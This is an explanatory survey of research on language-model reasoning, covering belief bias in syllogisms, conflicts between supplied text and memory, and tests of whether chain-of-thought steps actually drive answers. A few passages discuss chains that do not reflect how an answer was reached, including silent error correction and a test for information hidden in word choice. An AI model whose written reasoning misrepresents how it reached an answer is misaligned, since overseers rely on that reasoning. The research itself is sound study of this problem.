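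Stored facts about these vehicles could not have misled the model, but it seems to have learned in training to expect categories to follow simple rules. It applied that expectation in its chains even where the labels in the prompt contradicted it. The models could still use the labels when writing a chain, since they did as well with a chain as without one when Liu and colleagues explicitly told them to match the licence plates.

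## When world knowledge overrides the premises given

In the vehicle task, the models relied on prior expectations even though the prompt contained the right labels. They can also do this when given premises. If the task is to work out what follows from certain statements, or what a passage implies, the model should accept what it is given, whether or not it is true. Researchers have studied failures to do this in two main settings. In tests of deduction, a model may judge an argument valid because its conclusion is plausible, which psychologists call belief bias or a content effect. In tests of knowledge conflict, a model may answer from memory instead of from the text supplied.

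### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives this example: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. In another of the paper's examples, all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. This conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

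Someone with a belief bias tends to reject the argument about whales and accept the one about roses. The usual reference is a 1983 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, in which participants often judged invalid syllogisms valid when the conclusions were plausible.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each: one with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Twelve did better when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted, and the mean gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The table shows six of the models, with gaps based on unrounded scores.

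| Model | Correct when logic and plausibility agree | Correct when they conflict | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

Six of the 14 models judged at least 95% of the syllogisms correctly, and none of these had a gap above 8 points. The weaker models' gaps are harder to interpret. The test counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions are believable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where logic and plausibility agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% where they agree and 26% where they conflict,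 a gap of 52 points.

Llama 3.3 70B tends to reject arguments, and accepted only 47% of the valid ones. Its gap would still have been about 23 points if it had ignored plausibility but accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the same calculation gives about 30 points, slightly more than its measured gap, so the measured gap is not evidence of belief bias. Gemma 3 27B accepted most arguments, which is enough to explain its negative gap.

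Verdicts that changed when only the words changed are better evidence that content matters. Llama 3.3 70B gave different verdicts on a syllogism and its nonsense version 19% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these changes may be noise, but a general tendency to answer "invalid" cannot explain them, because the two versions have the same logical form.

### Belief bias with and without a chain

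Poddar and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step made no clear difference to accuracy. But their prompt still required a one-word reply, so many of the models may not have written out any reasoning.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran a better test of whether a chain helps. They used 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types, half with plausible conclusions and half with implausible ones. Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families judged a held-out part of the set, once directly and once with a chain of thought. Bertolazzi and colleagues then calculated each model's content effect, where A is its accuracy on each kind of argument:

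CE = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it correctly classified 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones, a difference of 39.1 points. For invalid arguments, it was right 98.0% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% when it was plausible, a difference of 30.5 points. The content effect is the average of these two differences, 34.8 points or 0.348. A score of 1 would mean that plausibility fully determined the verdicts. A model that called every argument invalid would score 0, so this measure avoids the main problem with the gaps in the other study.

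| Model | Content effect, direct → chain | Accuracy, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 → 0.147 | 75.7% → 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 → 0.095 | 81.6% → 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 → 0.014 | 86.0% → 96.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 → 0.064 | 90.9% → 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 → 0.021 | 87.3% → 97.5% |

A chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-32B, had little bias to begin with. Even with a chain, it recognised 98.7% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 87.4% of those with implausible ones. The improvement in the other models fits the pattern in letter counting, where the steps also come from the question. A model that works through the relations between whales, mammals and walking can reach a conclusion that contradicts the answer it would have given without those steps.

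A public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, used a similar measure, a score that rewards high accuracy combined with a low content effect (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3 4B had limited skill at syllogisms and a high content effect. It also warns that the ranking formula is so sensitive, and the sample so small, that an accurate system with little bias can lose too many points. The best content score that Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) obtained with small models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 27.80%, is therefore hard to compare with ordinary accuracy. Some entries, including *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reduced each argument to its logical form and had a program check its validity.

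Belief bias also affects reasoning about obligation and permission, and about what is certain or possible. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found content effects in both kinds of reasoning. They compared sentences that fit common sense with nonsense sentences and with sentences that contradict common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". That premise implies that a parent may choose not to care for their children. A model that rejects this step because the conclusion is morally unacceptable has judged the content instead of the inference.

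### Validity and plausibility in a model's activations

To find out why plausibility affects judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the activations just before a model gave its verdict. They averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

v(validity) = mean activation before "valid" − mean activation before "invalid"

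The result is a direction, a list of numbers describing how the activations shift as the verdict changes from invalid to valid. The same method, applied to single statements that the model judged true or false, gives a plausibility direction.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the study examined most closely, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The researchers also compared the validity direction with directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms. Those similarities were only −0.17 to 0.13, so the match between validity and plausibility does not arise merely because both tasks have two possible answers. Some of it may arise because "valid" and "true"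 are close in everyday language.

The next experiment changed each model's activations as it ran. Adding the plausibility direction could turn a verdict of "invalid" into "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity direction could also change whether the model judged a statement true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where a direction from one task could flip more than three-quarters of the verdicts in the other.

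These interventions show that the plausibility direction can change verdicts on validity. But Bertolazzi and colleagues added the full average difference between true and false statements, so the interventions do not show that reading a plausible conclusion normally shifts the activations that far. Two other results connect the directions to the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions also had larger content effects, with an increase of about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Shifting Qwen2.5-32B's activations away from the plausibility task and towards the validity task cut its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, with accuracy almost unchanged.

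Chains of thought reduced the bias without separating the directions for validity and plausibility. The similarity between the two directions did not differ significantly with and without a chain. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open why the bias fell, but their plots of the activations suggest a reason. With a chain, valid and invalid arguments formed tight, well-separated groups, while without one, many arguments lay close to the boundary. A small effect of plausibility could change the verdict only on arguments near the boundary. If this is right, the bias could return whenever an argument is too hard for the chain to settle.

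Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from the training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so the data would contain few valid arguments with false ones, such as arguments about walking whales. *FregeLogic* describes related work that located a mechanism for syllogisms inside a model and found that separate components brought world knowledge into that mechanism.

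### When a passage contradicts memory

The syllogism tests ask only about logical form. More often, people give a model a document and ask what it says or implies.

Suppose a passage states that Gustave Eiffel was born in 1841 and that his tower opened in 1901, when the real dates are 1832 and 1889. Asked how many years separate the two events, a model writes: "The passage gives 1841 for Eiffel's birth and 1901 for the opening. The tower opened for the 1889 World's Fair. 1889 − 1841 = 48." The chain quotes both altered dates correctly, then replaces the opening date with the one from memory. The answer of 48 years matches neither the passage, which implies 60, nor the real dates, which give 57.

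This chain is invalid, but it may still be faithful, since it shows where the model introduced 1889. In Wan and colleagues' terms, stored knowledge affected how the model wrote the chain. If the chain had correctly reached 60 and the model had still answered 57, stored knowledge would have affected how the model used the chain to answer.

Some questions require a model to combine a false premise with stored knowledge. For example, a question might ask which country the *Mona Lisa* would be in if the Louvre were in Rome. The model must accept the museum's new location but still recall that the painting hangs in the Louvre and that Rome is in Italy. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested multi-step questions of this kind, using both artificial and real data. The models often relied on stored knowledge alone. Simple fine-tuning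 did not reliably fix this and often damaged what the models already knew.

A chain can also include extended discussion of the conflict between the premises and world knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), which tests reasoning in counterfactual worlds, sorted the sentences in chains by function. One category covered confusion, knowledge conflicts and changes of plan, and ordinary chains contained much more of this text than chains written under FaR, the intervention the paper proposes.

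### Altered facts and false trails

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) tested knowledge conflict on questions that take two to four steps. One example asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A model gave the expected answer, Mike Medavoy, without seeing any text, so a correct answer to this question doesn't prove that a model read the text.

CRiT-QA keeps such questions but changes the facts behind them. A language model replaces the answer to each step with an invented name and rewrites the supporting passages to match. For instance, the film would keep its title but have a fictional distributor with a fictional founder. CRiT-QA then adds false trails, which are passages that lead from a step of the question to a wrong answer of the right type. A question with four steps has four trails, each leaving the correct path at a different step. Yun and colleagues told the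 models to answer only from the passages.

All ten models scored lower on CRiT-QA than on MuSiQue, the set of questions it adapts. For two of the models, Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

| Passages supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 35.0% | 59.1% |
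| Altered facts | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Altered facts and false trails | 19.3% | 47.7% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The altered facts lowered each model's score more than the false trails did. Small differences should be treated with caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the full test is 47.7% here but 44.3% in the main results. The zeros in the last row show that neither model could produce the invented answers from memory.

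Models scored lower on questions with more steps. GPT-4o fell from 43.8% on two-step questions to 31.9% on four-step ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. The four-step questions also come with more false trails, so these drops do not show that conflict with memory builds up over a longer chain.

Yun and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on passages with altered facts to the difficulty of overriding memory. They do not report whether the wrong answers matched the facts the models remembered. The rewriting may also have made some passages less clear.

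### Rules that contradict common sense

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle game *Baba Is You* to study what they call semantic inertia, the tendency of knowledge from training to override rules stated in the prompt. The game's rules are made of movable word blocks. Walls are obstacles while the blocks WALL IS STOP are lined up, but a player who pushes one of those blocks away can walk through walls. If the blocks spell WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls.

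The comparison used 45 levels whose rules fit common sense and 45 whose rules contradict it, such as LAVA IS SAFE. The models received the active rules and a map and had to produce a winning sequence of moves.

| Solver | Familiar rules | Conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, direct | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, with a chain | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with a chain | 28.9% | 20.0% |
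| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| People | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning helped Qwen2.5-72B on the conflicting levels but did not help Llama-3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasons before it answers, used about 1,240 reasoning tokens on familiar levels and 3,310 on conflicting ones, yet it solved far fewer of the conflicting levels. According to Xu and colleagues, models can explicitly acknowledge a changed rule and then plan as if the usual one applied, as in the Eiffel example.

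People also did worse on the conflicting levels. These puzzles may be harder in general, or people's own expectations about lava may have misled them. Scores fell by 13 points for people and 49 for Gemini 3 Pro, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the model's drop. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 75.6% of the conflicting levels when it was trained to write the current rules as code and a search program chose the moves.

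Xu and colleagues also measured how much prior knowledge influenced a single move. They subtracted the model's probability for the common-sense move from its probability for the move the rules required. A negative result means the model gave the common-sense move a higher probability.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 12B) | 0.155 | 0.030 | −0.112 |
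| Qwen (0.6B, 8B, 32B) | 0.484 | 0.172 | 0.089 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | −0.098 | −0.157 | −0.183 |

In all three model families, larger models gave more weight to common sense when the rules were written in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have stronger associations to suppress. The pattern reversed when the rules were written as code, and the result for Llama-3-70B rose to +0.290. But the result for the smallest Qwen model fell from 0.484 to 0.098, perhaps because the model read code poorly.

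This part of the study covers only 45 situations and three model sizes in each family. It also measures the model's immediate preference, before any chain of thought. Among the 14 models that judged syllogisms, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller belief-bias gaps, so more capable models are not always worse at setting knowledge aside.

### What a lower score on invented facts shows

A model may score lower on invented facts because its memory interferes with the text. Alternatively, memory may have helped it with the real facts by confirming an uncertain reading of the text, and it loses that help when the facts are invented. The invented text may also be harder to follow. A lower score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

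A comparison between unrelated sets of questions is especially weak, because one set may be harder. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier benchmark for making such a comparison, and instead pair each real document with fictional versions of it. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, marked the names, numbers and dates, and replaced them with invented ones of the same type, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Rules kept each version consistent, so if a document reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Each document has 12 questions and 10 fictional versions.

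In one fictional passage, a country called Velanthor gained its freedom in 1938, and its current government, the Sovereign Pact Stability Council, dates from 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from the same family, found both dates and correctly answered 11.

All nine models scored 1.3 to 5.3 points lower overall on the fictional documents. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. The largest loss on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% overall, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

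The fictional questions have the same structure as the originals, so they do not require more steps, but unfamiliar names could still make them harder to process. If that fully explained the drop in accuracy, the models should also have done worse on questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement. On reasoning questions of this kind, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. This suggests that unfamiliar names are not the whole explanation, though the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

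Tighidet and colleagues tested for interference by checking whether the models' wrong answers on fictional documents were the correct answers for the real ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions matched in this way. Because invented names might not have prompted the models to recall the real facts, the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

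The models therefore rarely replaced the whole calculation with a remembered answer, but memory could still have affected individual steps. In the Eiffel example, the remembered answer is 57 but the chain arrives at 48, so this check would not count it. Tighidet and colleagues also say that familiarity may influence intermediate reasoning without the model reproducing the original answer.

Partly fictional documents put familiar names in unfamiliar relations, which can contradict what a model remembers, while fully fictional documents mostly involve nothing it remembers. In six of the seven models tested, accuracy was lowest with 50% to 80% of the details replaced and recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points at full replacement. Interference from memory would produce this pattern, whereas accuracy should be lowest at full replacement if the loss of helpful memory were the only problem. However, the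 recovery is small and may be due to chance.

On this evidence, interference explains only a small part of the loss in MemoReason. More of it probably comes from the model no longer having familiar facts to rely on. The balance may differ in CRiT-QA, where the question still names a real film or person and the passages contradict what the model knows about them.

Chain-of-thought reasoning did not remove the gap between real and fictional documents in MemoReason. OLMo-3-7B-Think beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 on fictional ones, which widened the gap, but the two models also differ in their training. Within a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1, 4.4 and 4.4 points at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and these differences were not significant. Reasoning thus reduced belief bias in syllogisms much more clearly than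 it reduced the advantage of familiar facts. A syllogism contains everything needed to judge its validity, whereas with a document the model must also find the right details and keep them apart from what it remembers.

### When a model should trust its memory

Relying on memory is sensible when the question is about the real world and the premise is probably a mistake. A user who wants to mark the 125th anniversary of the Eiffel Tower's opening, believing it opened in 1901, needs to know that it opened in 1889. Someone who asks for help with a medicine but types a dose ten times too high also needs to be corrected. Yun and colleagues mention a benchmark called CREPE that tests whether models detect and correct false assumptions in questions. Such corrections would count as errors in CRiT-QA.

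The supplied premises should take priority over a model's memory when a user asks whether an argument is valid, poses a hypothetical or asks what a document says. They usually should too when the document is reliable and newer than the model's training data, since the remembered fact may be out of date. Both CRiT-QA and MemoReason told the models to use only the text, so any use of memory to change the facts was a mistake.

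Without such an instruction, a model can often answer from the passage and point out the conflict. For the Eiffel question, it could say that the passage implies 60 years but the real dates give 57. An answer of 48 helps neither kind of user, because it combines a date from the passage with one from memory.

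## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

If a model calculates from a passage that 60 years passed and then answers 57, a reader can see that the answer didn't come from the written steps. Usually, though, the steps and the answer agree. Reading the steps then can't show whether the answer depends on them, because they would look the same if the model had reached the answer before writing anything. Researchers therefore change the steps, for example by cutting them short or adding an error, and check whether the answer changes too.

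### What written steps add to a model's computation

A single pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of operations in sequence, and writing out steps allows more. Theorists have worked out how much these steps add to what transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can compute.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Problems in which each operation needs the result of the previous one seem to lie outside this class. One example is working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. A chain for this task lists the combined effect of the rearrangements so far. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently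 Serial Problems* (2024) found that small transformers without a chain were usually about 20% accurate on the task, no better than guessing.

How much a chain adds depends on its length. Let n be the length of the question and t the number of written steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved a result that *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates, leaving out logarithmic factors, as

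TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a simple model of a computer can solve in about t operations, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with about t written steps. Every problem in TIME(t) is also in CoT(t), so a long enough chain can reproduce any step-by-step computation, using the tokens as memory. There is also an upper limit on what t steps can achieve. If t grows only with the logarithm of the input length n, the chain adds little. If t can be any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

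These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. They also describe what happens as questions get longer, so a large model may still be able to solve a short word problem in a single pass. If a question needs more sequential work than one pass allows, a correct answer must depend on the written steps, unless the model has memorised the answer or guessed it.

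### Computation over filler tokens

Extra tokens can help even when they mean nothing. A row of dots gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel, though it doesn't allow a longer sequence of operations, because the dots can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

For several years models seemed unable to use this space without special training. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) got small transformers to use filler, but only by training them on chains whose parts could be computed in parallel. Newer models seem to be different, since the repeated "Let me think." helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what such models do with filler. They placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the answer, and gave the models no other guidance on how to solve it. The table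 shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name that must first be recalled | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and none on addition.

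Brauer and colleagues then read the activations at the dots with a logit lens, which shows the tokens that a model's intermediate activations make most likely. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

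To test whether the model used this information, they took two questions with the same given number but different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the activations came from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer although they describe nothing, so evidence that an answer depends on the tokens of a chain does not show that it depends on what they mean.

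### Four intervention tests

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic write 100 chains for each question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged only four sentences.

In the early-answering test, the chain is cut off after each sentence and the model is prompted for an answer. If one sentence or none is enough for the model to give the same answer as it does after the full chain, the later sentences probably did not determine that answer. In the added-mistakes test, another model rewrites one sentence with an error, and the original model continues from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably using its chain.

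One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. After the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model carried the error through its later steps into its answer. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

For both tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated a score that rises as the answer changes more often when they cut or corrupt the chain. The score is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever they make the cut or corruption.

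| Question set | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without → with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
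| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. On LogiQA it had the second-largest influence but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

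The other two tests checked whether a chain could help for reasons other than its stated content. A model might encode useful information in its choice of words. To check this, another model paraphrased the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against this kind of encoding. The filler test replaced the chain with rows of dots to check whether the extra computation alone could explain the benefit. The dots gave no improvement over having no chain, and slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

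Brauer and colleagues' results mean that this last finding does not hold for all newer models. Researchers still use the test to score chains. *CASE* (2026), for example, counts how often the answer changes when dots replace the chain. It also uses an early-answering score and a test that changes the supplied context but keeps the chain. A model that can compute over dots might recover its answer from a long row of them, which would make the original chain look unused even if the model had relied on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "...", citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

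### Larger models and easier questions

To compare models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and so did models of any given size on easier sums. They attribute this to a capable model's ability to predict the answer confidently without the steps. If so, the better a model is at a task, the less its chain reveals about how it got the answer.

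*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. It found a similar pattern under some conditions, but not the same turning point. Measured faithfulness was already falling above 7 billion parameters in the Llama 2 family and above 1 billion in the Pythia DPO family.

They also found a flaw. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with and without a chain, and so appear to ignore its steps. To correct for this, they divided the measure by the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter after they had shuffled the options:

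corrected score = (share of same answers with and without a chain) / (share of same letters after shuffling)

With the corrected score, the small models no longer looked unfaithful. But that score was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the original measure. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another can explain.) Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may reflect little more than accuracy, and warned against using it to judge faithfulness.

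Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. With four options, a model that guesses at random gives the same answer twice 25% of the time and picks the same letter after a shuffle 25% of the time, so its corrected score is 1. A model that is always right gives the same answer 100% of the time but picks the same letter after a shuffle only about 25% of the time, because the right option moves, so its score is 4. Dividing by the same-letter rate therefore raises the scores of accurate models regardless of how they use their chains of thought.

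A model that is right on 95% of questions both with and without a chain of thought must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. High agreement on easy questions is therefore unavoidable, even if the model works through every step when it has a chain. Agreement shows whether the model needed the chain, but not whether it used it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between tests of whether a model needs its chain and tests of whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next.

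### Planted errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains and often check them, so they may respond differently to a planted error. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the argument opposed the answer that the model's own reasoning had supported.

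A model passes on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- its original reasoning, explanation and answer agree, or it gives a specific reason for any change of position;
- the same is true of its output after the planted argument;
- the position taken in its new reasoning, or its final answer, differs from the original.

On average, the models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26.1%. Model size had no consistent effect. Qwen3's pass rate rose from 42.0% at 8 billion parameters to 73.3% at 32 billion, while gpt-oss's fell from 32.1% at 20 billion to 27.5% at 120 billion. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the score once the researchers controlled for model and task. Pass rates were lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest in legal questions (70.2%).

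A model can reason well and still fail the third condition. Suppose it receives the flawed television calculation, writes that the figure should be 24% and not 20%, and returns to 7.2%. Its reasoning and answer support the same conclusion as before, so it fails by Han and colleagues' formulas, even though its chain openly records how it dealt with the error.

This does not explain most of the failures. The most common failure was inconsistency after the planted argument, and the second most common was an unchanged position. Many of the inconsistent models moved to a different answer without identifying the flaw in the argument. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a chain of thought calculates a hypotenuse of 16 but then uses 13 when adding up the sides. They report that such corrections are frequent in multi-step mathematics, where models can use memorised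 knowledge to get past a flawed step. Han and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming create more opportunities for silent repairs because a model must fix any error before it can finish.

Models also openly correct errors that researchers did not plant. In some of the *GRACE* chains that reached a right answer despite a bad step, the model partly recognised the problem in a later step and adjusted its conclusion. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks where step-by-step computation helps, reasoning models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. On the logic test LogiQA2, however, the ordinary models recovered more often.

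*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts bad text at the start of the reasoning, in nearly the same way as RFEval, but for the opposite purpose. It treats a model as fully recovered if its accuracy does not fall. A model that openly rejects the text and keeps its correct answer would pass that test and fail RFEval, so a percentage from either should be reported with a description of what the models wrote after the error.

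### Steps that matter and steps with a substitute

Other researchers have asked which steps in a chain affect the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Their measure of confidence is a margin, M. It is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the best alternative, divided by the typical spread of its scores so that different models can be compared. The effect of the corruption is then

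NLDD = 100 × (M before − M after) / |M before|

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 5, NLDD is −25, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after the corruption.

The study used three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, and 100 problems for each of three tasks. The table gives the average NLDD for two of the tasks, word problems (GSM8K) and artificial logic problems (PrOntoQA), and the step where corruption had the largest effect.

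| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLDD, word problems | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| NLDD, logic problems | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Peak step, word problems (of 8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Peak step, logic problems (of 16) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

All three models depended heavily on their written steps in the word problems. On the logic problems, Gemma was right 99% of the time but became more confident in the right answer when its chain was damaged. It evidently had another way of reaching the answer, and the written steps, if anything, hindered it. On the third task, matching brackets, NLDD was below 13 for every model.

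Ye and colleagues call the peak the reasoning horizon and place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, with later steps adding little or doing harm. Their own figures vary more widely, with the peak at step 5 of 8 (63%) for DeepSeek-Coder on word problems and at the last step for two of the three models on logic, where there is no later decline to observe. They also acknowledge that a low NLDD at some step may mean either that the model makes little use of that step or that the steps before it were already enough.

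The triangle from the start shows why the difference matters. If someone deletes the line that adds 25 and 144, the model can recalculate 169 from the two lengths, or recall that a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 has a hypotenuse of 13. The answer stays the same, even though the model may have used the deleted line when it was there. Either of two steps can also be enough to reach the answer, so that removing one has no effect but removing both changes the answer. Tests that change one step at a time will miss both kinds of dependence.

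*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reasoning model may write a deleted step again. The researchers found that important planning statements tended to come back after removal, but had large effects when removed completely. Someone who deleted such a statement once and let the model continue would see little effect and wrongly conclude that the statement was idle.

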